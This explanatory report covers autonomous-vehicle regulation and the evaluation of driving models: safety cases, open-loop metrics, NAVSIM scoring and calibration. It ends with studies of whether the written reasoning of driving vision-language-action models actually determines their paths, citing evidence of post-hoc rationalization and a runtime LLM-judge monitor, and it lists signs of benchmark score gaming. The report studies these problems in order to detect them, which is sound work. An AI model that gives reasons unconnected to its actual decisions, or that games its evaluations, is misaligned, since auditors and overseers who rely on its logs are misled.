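In some countries, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while in others the manufacturer certifies the vehicle. The UN rules of June 2026 therefore have two versions, as Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a common text that the US, Canada and China can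 adopt through their own rules.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Under both versions, the manufacturer must set out its simulation, track and road results in a safety case and maintain an audited safety management system. Gardner (2026) adds that vehicles must record safety data and manufacturers must report incidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the UN working group told delegates that the rules rely on these measures more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Mondaq also lists a prohibition on self-modifying AI, which would presumably exclude a network that retrains itself on the road.

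In the EU, national authorities can approve driverless vehicles, but only up to 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can demand extra scenarios, and the tests include a moving object hidden from the car at first. The car must stop for the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The manufacturer specifies what that is, so the authority should check whether the specification covers a crawling toddler.

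Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise vehicles and license operators, and a company will be answerable for how each vehicle drives. In July 2026, Gardner still expected the secondary legislation needed to put this into practice. China's industry ministry is drafting mandatory standards for Level 3, at which a driver must take over on request, and Level 4. It is basing them on the UN text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

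US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, but no federal standard covers how well an automated car drives, as Axios reports in *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). NHTSA has asked for public comments on the UN draft. Zoox needed a federal exemption because its robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals. It also needs permission from each state, and in August 2026 it could charge passengers only in Nevada, according to InsideEVs' *Here's How Zoox's Robotaxi Safety Testing Will Work*. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission authorises passenger services. The department's 2018 deployment rules, which it began to revise in 2025, required manufacturers to certify that they had judged their vehicles safe based on their own tests.

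For robots, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will still assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. This requirement could apply to a learned person detector that stops a robot arm, but probably not to a policy that only moves the arm while a conventional controller provides the protection. It is unclear whether a network that never changes after sale counts as "self-evolving".

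### Waymo's criteria and Zoox's single number

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new version of its system is ready. Six concern behaviour: avoiding collisions initiated by others, the predicted collision rate, obstructing traffic, obeying traffic rules, driving near pedestrians and cyclists, and handling situations with a high potential for injury. The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verified requirements, software bugs, unresolved risks and monitoring in the field. The hidden pedestrian could come up under at least four of the behavioural criteria, so one test may reveal a weakness that another misses.

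Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation. The staff responsible for each method report their results, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can limit where a new version drives, how quickly it spreads through the fleet and how many miles it covers. At a predicted rate of one injury per 2 million miles, a cap of 200,000 miles limits the expected number of injuries to 0.1. The cap also limits the harm if the prediction is wrong, but it does not reduce the risk to each pedestrian the car meets.

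Zoox combines the risks from its driving software, its vehicles and its operations into one estimate of miles per collision, injury or death. A software release, hardware change or new procedure has to keep the estimate within the company's targets. The risks must be added as rates, because miles per event cannot be summed. Suppose the software causes one injury per 2 million miles, and vehicle faults and operating errors each cause one per 10 million. The total is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7 injuries per million miles, or about one per 1.4 million miles. If operating errors actually cause five times as many injuries, the total rises to 1.1 per million miles, or about one per 0.9 million.

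Favarò and colleagues think a fully quantitative total is currently unachievable for such a complex system, so Waymo's reviewers weigh the twelve criteria together by judgement. A single number makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but it is only as reliable as its least reliable important component, and one such component, the rate of human error in remote support, is hard to estimate. Zoox acknowledges that very rare events hardly affect the total, so it also requires its robotaxi to do at least as well as a nominal human driver in a separate set of simulated collision-avoidance tests.

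Neither account includes enough numbers for an outsider to check the decision. Favarò and colleagues leave out Waymo's targets. Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that the company discloses neither the margin nor its current estimate.

### When developers judge their own case

Each company chooses its own criteria, produces the evidence and approves the release, and has a financial interest in approving it. At Waymo, different employees write the safety case and run the tests, and another employee checks the safety case for bias. This can catch honest mistakes, but it doesn't remove the company's financial interest in approving the release.

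The developer should arguably write the safety case, since it knows the system best and has the data, but it is harder to justify letting the developer make the final judgement too. Outsiders currently have little data to judge from. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so nobody outside can calculate a crash rate. An outside assessor would also need agreed acceptance criteria. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, participants reported no generally effective way to set such criteria or argue that a system is safe.

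Under type approval, an authority makes the final decision, but much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer. The authority's review is more independent if it can choose some of the tests, as the EU's parking rules allow, and inspect the original logs, including those from failed runs.

A developer can also publish its criteria and predicted event rates before release, so that outsiders can compare them with the results. Zoox makes this comparison internally. Its safety chief, Qi Hommes, told Axios that 3 million miles of driving had given the company quite high confidence in its predictions. That distance may be enough to check predictions of minor collisions, but it is too short to check predictions of deaths, which occur about once in 80 million miles of ordinary US driving.

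## Scoring predictions against recorded driving

After stating its safety claim, a team can gather evidence most cheaply from recorded driving. It runs the model on thousands of recorded scenes, compares each prediction with what happened, and can repeat the test after every change to the model. These scores can't establish that a car is safe, because the car never carries out its plans and small errors can't compound. But some scores correlate with closed-loop driving performance much better than others.

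### Distance from the recorded path

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and recorded positions. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last time step. With predicted positions $\hat y_t$ and recorded positions $y_t$ over $T$ steps,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t - y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat y_T - y_T\rVert$$

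In the recording, the car is travelling at 40 km/h with a pedestrian 18 metres ahead. The driver starts braking after half a second and stops just short of her. The table compares three plans with the recording, using one position per second.

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 10.36 | 15.47 | 15.84 | | | Stops 2 m short |
| Plan: brake at once | 8.11 | 10.29 | 10.29 | 4.3 | 5.6 | Stops 8 m short |
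| Plan: brake after 1 s | 11.11 | 19.22 | 21.40 | 3.4 | 5.6 | Hits her at 23 km/h |
| Plan: never brake | 11.11 | 22.22 | 33.33 | 8.3 | 17.5 | Hits her at 40 km/h |

The plan that brakes after one second has errors of 0.75, 3.75 and 5.56 metres, which average 3.4. It hits the pedestrian, yet it has a lower ADE than the plan that brakes at once, and the same FDE. Both metrics count stopping 5.6 metres too early and 5.6 metres too late as the same size of error.

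Forecasters usually output $K$ possible futures, and benchmarks then count only the closest one. These "minimum" forms are called minADE and minFDE:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k \le K} \text{ADE}_k, \qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_{k \le K} \text{FDE}_k$$

This is reasonable for other road users, since a forecast should not be penalised for including the possibility that a pedestrian might wait, but it is misleading for the car's own plan. Suppose a model gives 10% probability to the recorded stop, 60% to braking after one second and 30% to never braking. Its minADE is zero, while a model that always brakes at once scores 4.3 metres. Yet a car that followed the first model's most probable plan would hit the pedestrian. Baniodeh and colleagues also report a weighted ADE, which multiplies each error by the probability of that future. For the first model, this is 0.6 × 3.35 + 0.3 × 8.33 = 4.5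 metres, slightly worse than the model that always brakes at once.

Making more guesses also lowers the minimum error, even if the model is no better. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) showed this on Waymo's public dataset. Its baseline assumed constant velocity and made one guess, which was off by an average of 11 metres for vehicles over eight seconds. For the best learned model, the closest of six guesses was off by an average of 1.34 metres, so the comparison overstates how much the model had learned.

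Miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the $K$ guesses is close enough to the recording at a chosen time. Waymo's version has separate tolerances along and across the direction of travel, and both are looser for faster road users and later times.

Mean average precision (mAP) also accounts for the model's confidence. The scorer sorts all guesses from most to least confident and works down the list. For each road user, the first guess within the tolerances counts as correct, and every other guess counts as a false alarm. At each point, precision is the share of guesses so far that are correct, and recall is the share of road users with a correct guess so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and confident wrong guesses reduce it most. The scorer computes it separately for eight path shapes, including left turns and U-turns, and takes the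 mean, so rare U-turns count as much as driving straight. In the experiment by Ettinger and colleagues, mAP was highest with three guesses for forecasts of three and five seconds, and with six guesses for eight seconds. The shapes do not separate cases by danger, so a pedestrian who walks out from between parked cars can fall in the same group as one who crosses at a green light.

### NAVSIM's score

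*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a public benchmark that scores a plan by its consequences. The planner receives recorded sensor data and commits to a single four-second plan. A simple vehicle model follows it while the other road users replay their recorded motion. The planner never observes the results, so the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this as an open-loop test with metrics taken from simulation. The score for one scene is

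$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

- $NC$ (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- $DAC$ (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
- $TTC$ (time to collision) is 0 if the car at any moment comes too close to a collision, assuming it kept its speed and heading.
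- $C$ (comfort) depends on whether acceleration, and how abruptly it changes, stay within limits.
- $EP$ (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene could safely cover.

The collision and drivable-area terms multiply the rest of the score. If progress is 0.6 and everything else is perfect, the score is (5 + 2 + 3)/12 = 0.83. If the car also causes a collision with a cyclist, the score drops to 0. Hitting a traffic cone instead halves it to 0.42. A car that stays parked in a harmless scene could score 7/12, or 0.58.

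The benchmark averages these scores over all scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against averaging the sub-scores first and then applying the formula. Suppose one scene is perfect and another has full progress and comfort but ends in a collision, with $NC$ and $TTC$ both 0. The average score is 0.50, but applying the formula to the averaged sub-scores gives 0.5 × 9.5/12 = 0.40.

Most driving is easy enough that a planner that held its speed and heading scored 79 out of 100 on the unfiltered recordings, against 91 for the human drivers. NAVSIM therefore drops scenes in which this planner scores more than 80. It also drops scenes in which the human scores less than 80, to ensure that an acceptable solution exists and remove faulty labels. On the resulting test set, the constant-speed planner scores 21, a "blind" network that receives only the car's own motion and route scores 66, and the human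 drivers score 95. The filter may also remove some real near misses, which a safety team would want to keep.

The best planners now nearly match the human score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for a camera-only planner called DrivoR, against 94.8 for the human drivers. The benchmark's second version, from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), is harder. It adds synthetic images from positions the car might reach after its first plan and has the planner plan again from there. The follow-up scenes closest to where the first plan ended count most. This version also has gates for traffic lights and driving direction, but *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that it does not penalize a planner for any violation the recorded human also committed, such as running a red light.

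### Which scores track closed-loop driving

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch compared open-loop scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short simulated routes with traffic that reacts to the car. The benchmark's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The researchers collected published results for planners with both kinds of score and calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

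| Open-loop score | Planners | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| NAVSIM progress only | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM collision term only | 8 | 0.45 |

Lower displacement error is better, so a useful error metric would have a correlation near −1 with the driving score. The reported correlation of −0.36 is not statistically significant, and calculating it from the errors and driving scores printed in the paper gives −0.14. Either figure supports the conclusion that displacement error did not predict the driving score.

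The eight planners' collision terms all lay between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, so they do little to distinguish the planners. The driving score also starts from route completion, which gives an advantage to planners that get further. The table therefore doesn't show that progress measures safety better than collisions do. For a team that cares mainly about collisions, the more relevant comparison is between its open-loop scores and closed-loop collisions.

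The planner SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overly cautious driving. That explanation is doubtful, because SafeDrive made more progress along the route on NAVSIM than the two planners ranked above it.

With only eight planners, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 is roughly 0.5 to 0.98 by a standard approximation, and the intervals for progress and the collision term overlap heavily. The planners also differ in their sensors, networks and training data. Most of the driving scores come from single runs, although repeated runs of one model can differ by about five points. The sample includes only planners whose developers published both scores.

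*NAVSIM* supports the same conclusion with a larger comparison of 151 planners in the nuPlan simulator, many of them variants of one another. For each of the five types of planner, NAVSIM's score tracked closed-loop results better than a distance-based score did.

### Why Waymo found a closer link

In Waymo's scaling study, models with lower open-loop error also had fewer closed-loop failures. Baniodeh and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their forecasting models to plan a route for one car. Each model then drove in 30-second simulated scenes with a mixture of replayed and reactive traffic. Some models drive more assertively than others, so the researchers adjusted them all to a similar level. As training compute grew, failures fell along the same kind of curve as the training loss, levelling off towards a floor. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much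 more or much less progress than the human driver. The two progress conditions measure similarity to a human, so some agreement with open-loop error was likely from the start.

Waymo's result is compatible with Bosch's because Waymo compared models of a single design. When two designs are compared, one may have a fault, such as jerky plans, that barely affects displacement error.

| Model | Displacement error (m) | Failures per 100 scenes |
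|---|---|---|
| A, small | 1.0 | 20 |
| A, large | 0.8 | 15 |
| B, small | 0.9 | 40 |
| B, large | 0.7 | 30 |

Within each design, the model with the lower displacement error fails less often, but across all four models the rank correlation between error and failures is exactly zero. Displacement error can therefore help a team choose between sizes of one model, but it is a poor guide to choosing between designs. Even within one design, the error is a useful guide only if the models' training is comparable. The planner LTFv6 kept the same design when its training data changed, yet it predicted better and drove worse after the extra training.

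### Accurate forecasts and crashes

A forecast's value also depends on the planner that uses it. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined several forecasters with two conventional planners in 50 difficult nuPlan scenes. One planner used only the most probable future of each road user, while the other made contingency plans for several.

| Forecaster | minADE over six guesses (m) | Score and collisions, most probable future | Score and collisions, contingency plans |
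|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0.746, 12% | 0.881, 2% |
| MTR, 65 million parameters | 0.60 | 0.697, 12% | 0.818, 8% |
| MTR-Mini, 9 million parameters | 0.64 | 0.697, 16% | 0.850, 2% |

The planner with contingency plans drove better with the smaller, less accurate forecaster. It collided in one scene with that forecaster and in four with the larger one, which is only weak evidence that smaller models are better. The choice of planner mattered more. Even with perfect foresight, the simpler planner collided in six of the 50 scenes, while the planner with contingency plans collided in one.

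Bouzidi and colleagues also found that some forecasts switched between manoeuvres from one moment to the next, which made the simpler planner drive jerkily. Standard benchmarks use one forecast per scene, so they cannot detect this switching.

A model's plans can be closer to the human path in runs that end in a crash than in runs it completes. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, tested VaVAM in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets. Plans from runs that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path, compared with 2.0 metres in completed runs. One possible reason is that runs that end early leave less time to drift away from the path, so the result does not show that staying close to it causes crashes.

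The researchers then smoothed the middle of each plan and kept its endpoint. This changed VaVAM's displacement error by three centimetres but raised its closed-loop score by 16.5 points. UniAD's error grew by three centimetres and its score rose by 9.5 points. Much of VaVAM's gain was in comfort. On the full set of 185 scenes, its comfort score rose from 14 to 97, while its no-collision score rose only from 52 to 54. DrivoR, which almost matches humans on NAVSIM, scored 34.6 out of 100 on the same scenes. The two scales are not directly comparable, and some HUGSIM scenes include deliberately aggressive drivers, but the result shows that a near-human NAVSIM score guarantees little about performance on HUGSIM.

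### A scoring procedure

1. Reserve whole drives for testing, because neighbouring scenes from one drive are nearly identical. Use a separate set of drives to choose between versions of the model, and publish both lists.
2. For forecasts, report minADE, miss rate and mAP with the value of $K$. Score the most confident forecast separately, and measure how much forecasts change between moments.
3. For plans, score the one trajectory that the car would carry out. Report collisions, leaving the road, time to collision, progress and violations of motion limits separately.
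4. Run the constant-speed planner and a blind network on the same scenes, to show how much of the score requires no understanding of the scene.
5. Split every result into common and rare cases, and state how many scenes each group contains.

For the split, Bouzidi and colleagues looked for scenes in which the car and another road user would reach the point where their paths cross at nearly the same time. For each of the two, they divided the distance to that point by the current speed, which gives the time $\tau$ left until arrival. They then took the smallest gap between the two times at any moment $t$ in the scene:

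$$\Delta = \min_t \lvert \tau_1(t) - \tau_2(t) \rvert$$

The selection was limited to scenes in which $\Delta$, the difference between two road users' arrival times at the point where their paths cross, was at most three seconds. For example, a car 22 metres from the crossing point at 11 metres per second and a pedestrian 3 metres from it at 1.5 metres per second would both arrive in two seconds, so $\Delta$ is zero. The team should add groups from its hazard list, such as people who step out from between parked cars.

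The average error across all scenes can fall even when the error in rare scenes rises. Suppose 95% of scenes are common, with an average error of 0.30 metres, and 5% are rare, with an average error of 2.0 metres. If a new version of the model lowers the error in common scenes to 0.27 metres but raises it by a fifth in rare scenes, to 2.4 metres, the overall average still falls from 0.385 to 0.377 metres.

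### Testing stated probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. To test this for an event such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, an engineer groups forecasts by probability and counts how often the event occurred in each group.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Expected events | Observed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
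| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 210 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 190 |

A planner that relies on the 1% forecasts underestimates the risk by a factor of three, even though all three points lie close to the diagonal on an ordinary chart of stated against observed frequency. Detecting this error takes many examples. If the 1% forecasts were accurate, 100 of them would produce one event on average, but three or more about 8% of the time.

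*Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) applied this test to whole trajectories by counting how often each predicted future was the closest to the recording. One future is always the closest, even when all are badly wrong, so engineers should also report the miss rate.

If the probabilities are wrong, engineers can adjust them using separate recordings without retraining the network, as *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes. They then need new recordings to check the correction, and should check it separately for each rare group.

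Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If one pedestrian in 200 steps out, a model that gives every pedestrian a probability of 0.5% is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify which one will. The negative log-likelihood, which *DD-MDN* (2026) uses to train a forecaster of human motion, measures both calibration and the ability to tell such cases apart. It is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. For an event with a true probability of 30%, a forecast of 30% gives an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for a forecast of 10% and 0.69 for 50%.

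### Signs of a gamed score

A score can rise without any improvement in driving, sometimes without anyone intending it. Several patterns should prompt a closer look:

- The error falls only when the model makes more guesses, and the most confident guess is no better.
- The collision score rises while progress falls. The planner may be avoiding collisions by hardly moving.
- A blind network comes close to the best result. This happened with displacement errors on nuScenes, where about three quarters of the scenes involve simple straight driving.
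- The gain is no larger than the difference between training runs. Three copies of one planner, trained with different random seeds, scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4 on NAVSIM, so a developer who publishes only the best run can gain a point by luck.
- The developer trained the planner on the score itself. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM challenge learned to predict the benchmark's sub-scores and used them to choose its plans. This is a legitimate way to build a planner, but the same score is then weaker evidence that it drives well.
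- The score rises on the public test set but not on newly recorded drives or in closed loop.

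## Testing whether stated reasoning explains the motion

Some driving models, such as Alpamayo-R1, write a reason before they output a path. Developers usually score the text against reference answers and the path against a recording. A model can do well on both scores even if its text has no influence on its path.

When a model writes a reason for its planned path, readers may assume that the path follows from the reason and that the reason follows from the scene. If both were true, a reviewer could learn why a car braked by reading a log. NVIDIA says that written reasoning makes the decisions of its Alpamayo models "inspectable and auditable for safety validation".

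Whether a model's stated reasoning determines its path is a separate question from whether that reasoning is accurate. A model might choose its path directly from the images and add a plausible reason, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call post-hoc rationalization in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*. Or the path might follow the text even though the text places a vehicle in the wrong lane. Agreement between the text and the path does not show that the text determined the path, because both may follow something else, such as a navigation instruction to turn left.

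### Changing the reason while keeping the scene

In October 2026, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested the first claim by editing what the models had written. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used this procedure:

1. Run the model on a recorded scene and save its reason.
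2. Feed the unedited reason back in and generate a path. This is the baseline, and it also checks that the software for inserting text works.
3. Insert an edited reason and generate the path again, with the same images, recorded motion and random seed.
4. Measure the average distance between the two paths.
5. Subtract the distance caused by a harmless paraphrase, because a network can react to any change of wording.
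6. Divide by the distance caused by blanking the cameras, which gives a scale for each model.

Three of the edits change the meaning of the text. Negation uses a template to reverse the decision, a rewrite uses a language model to introduce a mistake such as "left" for "right", and a swap substitutes the decision from another scene. Two other edits remove the meaning by deleting the text or replacing it with the same number of filler tokens.

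Let $a_{\text{self}}$ be the baseline path, $a_T$ the path after edit $T$, and $D$ the average distance between two paths. The effect of the edit is then

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

Take the car at 40 km/h with a pedestrian 18 metres ahead. The positions below, in metres, are invented.

| Input | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average distance from baseline |
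|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reason: "Brake because a pedestrian is stepping out" | 10.36 | 15.47 | 15.84 | |
| Paraphrase: "Stop for the person walking into the road" | 10.36 | 15.57 | 16.04 | 0.10 |
| Negation: "The path is clear, so keep the current speed" | 10.46 | 16.07 | 17.04 | 0.63 |
| Cameras blanked | 11.11 | 22.22 | 33.33 | 8.33 |

The effect of the negation is 0.63 − 0.10 = 0.53 metres, or 6% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The car still stops a metre short of the pedestrian, even though the path is clear according to the text. If the car had followed the text and kept its speed, the effect would have been 8.23 metres, or 99%. The researchers average each effect over all scenes before dividing one by the other.

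Blanking the cameras does not set an upper limit, so the percentage does not measure the share of the decision that comes from the text. The distance also does not account for direction, so a car that sped up when told to stop would count as responding to the text.

### Results for four models

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo 1.5. They used 799 scenes from the public DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's driving data. The percentages below are calculated from the distances they report.

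| Model and data | Cameras blanked | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 2.37 m | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 2.58 m | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 2.41 m | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 3.24 m | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 3.28 m | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

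Removing the text generally affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its content did, perhaps because these models had rarely planned without it. ORION's planner receives a summary vector from the language model instead of the written words, so a weak response to changes in the text is unsurprising.

Alpamayo 1.5 shows why a test should edit the stated reason in several ways, since deletion alone can miss the text's influence. Deleting the reason moved the path by half a centimetre on average, while negating it moved the path by 60 centimetres. Apparently, the model can produce nearly the same path without the text, but text that contradicts the scene can change the path.

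The KAIST paper says the Alpamayo-R1 model it tested was trained only by supervision, whereas NVIDIA's own paper also reports reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between reasoning and motion. NVIDIA's public release left out the reinforcement-trained weights, which probably explains the difference. The Alpamayo-R1 results therefore don't show what that reward achieved. Alpamayo 1.5 did receive reinforcement learning, and it responded more consistently to changes in meaning. Manalu and colleagues say the two models differ only in this last stage of training, but NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1.5* also lists a newer backbone, so either change could explain the greater consistency.

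### Erasing the object that the reason names

To test the second claim, the KAIST team erased the object that a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, from every camera image that showed it. They used an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded scenes where a trace remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. They then reran the model to get a new reason and a new path. The samples contained 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

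None of the new reasons treated the erased object as still present. This is encouraging, but a model that merely described the images would also pass this test. The new path did not always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right around a truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left, but its path stayed almost the same. The paper gives examples of such mismatches but doesn't count them.

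The team also checked unedited outputs in which the stated reason named a direction. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 NVIDIA scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both about the rate expected by chance.

The Alpamayo figures may overstate the problem. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning was to nudge left, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved right, and the car had moved 1.5 metres left within its lane. A check of only the path's endpoint would count this as a contradiction.

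AutoVLA's reasoning text and planned path nearly always agree on direction, but changing the meaning of the text has little effect on the path. They may agree simply because both follow the navigation instruction that the model receives.

### CausalDriveBench

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) reached a harsher conclusion, calling the written reasoning "functionally decorative" with respect to action. In a scene where the car accelerates through a green light, the researchers replaced the model's stated reason with five others, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the path depended on the reason, it should have taken five different shapes. Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change, even when the researchers hid both the images and the motion history. The path of another model, OpenREAD, varied with the reason only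 when they hid the images.

This conflicts with the KAIST results for Alpamayo 1.5. The KAIST results deserve more weight because they cover 349 driving events and control for wording, while Chembu and colleagues compared plotted paths from a single scene. Both findings could be true if the text affects the motion in some scenes but not in others. Yu and colleagues cite a simulation study, *VLADriveBench*, which found that reasoning influences the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION.

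CausalDriveBench consists mostly of 7,285 questions about cause and effect in a scene and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. The models' accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to the quality of their planned paths, with a correlation of about −0.1 between accuracy and path error.

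Only the text differs in the altered scenes. The text may state that the light is red while the cameras show green, and the test counts the model's path as a failure if it does not change. But a car that follows its cameras instead of a false sentence may be safer. The test therefore provides evidence about whether the stated reason explains the motion, but little evidence about whether the motion is safe.

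### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects how the policy chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For instance, learning to write about pedestrians may teach a network to notice them, even if it later plans directly from the images. The researchers compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, and the paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

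In their July 2026 study, the researchers also tried to train the planner for faithfulness. A critic network called Pinocchio checks five links in each output: from images to scene description, from description to justification, from justification to manoeuvre, and from both manoeuvre and justification to path. During reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded the planner for low path error and for links that the critic judged consistent. They trained on US driving and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

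| Training | Path error | Outputs judged fully consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for path error | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward for path error and Pinocchio's verdict | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Compared with training on path error alone, consistency was 18 points higher, but path error was also about 4% higher. Consistency was 4 points higher than with the best alternative. Google's Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final outputs, so part of the consistency gain may come from learning to match Gemini's judgments.

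Foutter and colleagues also report a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5 in responding to hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, that they added to 66 scenes. Both the stated reason and the path were appropriate to the hazard in about five scenes, compared with three for Alpamayo 1.5. All of these tests were open-loop. Foutter and colleagues point out that a policy could pass every consistency check and still compute its path without using the text.

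### Comparing the reason with the path while driving

If a car outputs "change lane left" as its reason but plans a left turn into the kerb, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. Yu and colleagues propose a runtime monitor to catch such mismatches, first presented in August 2026. The monitor gives the reason and the planned path to a second model, the judge, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The best version also gives the judge the path's distance from the centre of the lane, so that following a bend isn't mistaken for changing lanes.

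A stated reason can be used to judge a path only if the reason itself is reliable. The researchers inspected 150 reasons that Alpamayo 1.5 wrote in a simulator and judged 50 unreliable, 43 of them because they made a claim the images did not support. They found 61 of 75 reasons for keeping the lane reliable, but only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes. They then tested the monitor on the 100 reliable reasons. By the researchers' own judgement, 26 of the 100 accompanying paths were inconsistent with their reasons, and 9 of the 100 were unsafe.

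| Judge | Inconsistent paths flagged (of 26) | Consistent paths flagged (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 | No figure |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

Inconsistency is a warning sign, since 27% of the inconsistent paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones. But even with the most accurate judge, only 7 of 25 alarms concerned an unsafe path. The model plans ten times a second, and the only judge that nearly kept up raised an alarm for 38 of the 91 safe paths. With Qwen3.5-4B, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of inconsistencies caught from 88% to 60%.

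The monitor also cannot detect a dangerous path that matches its stated reason. Two of the nine unsafe paths matched their stated reasons, as did five of 15 in a separate set of hazardous scenes. On the road, the monitor would need an automatic way to reject unreliable reasons, which people did in the experiment. The researchers tested the monitor on saved outputs, so nobody yet knows whether acting on its alarms would make driving safer.

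### What written reasoning can add to a safety case

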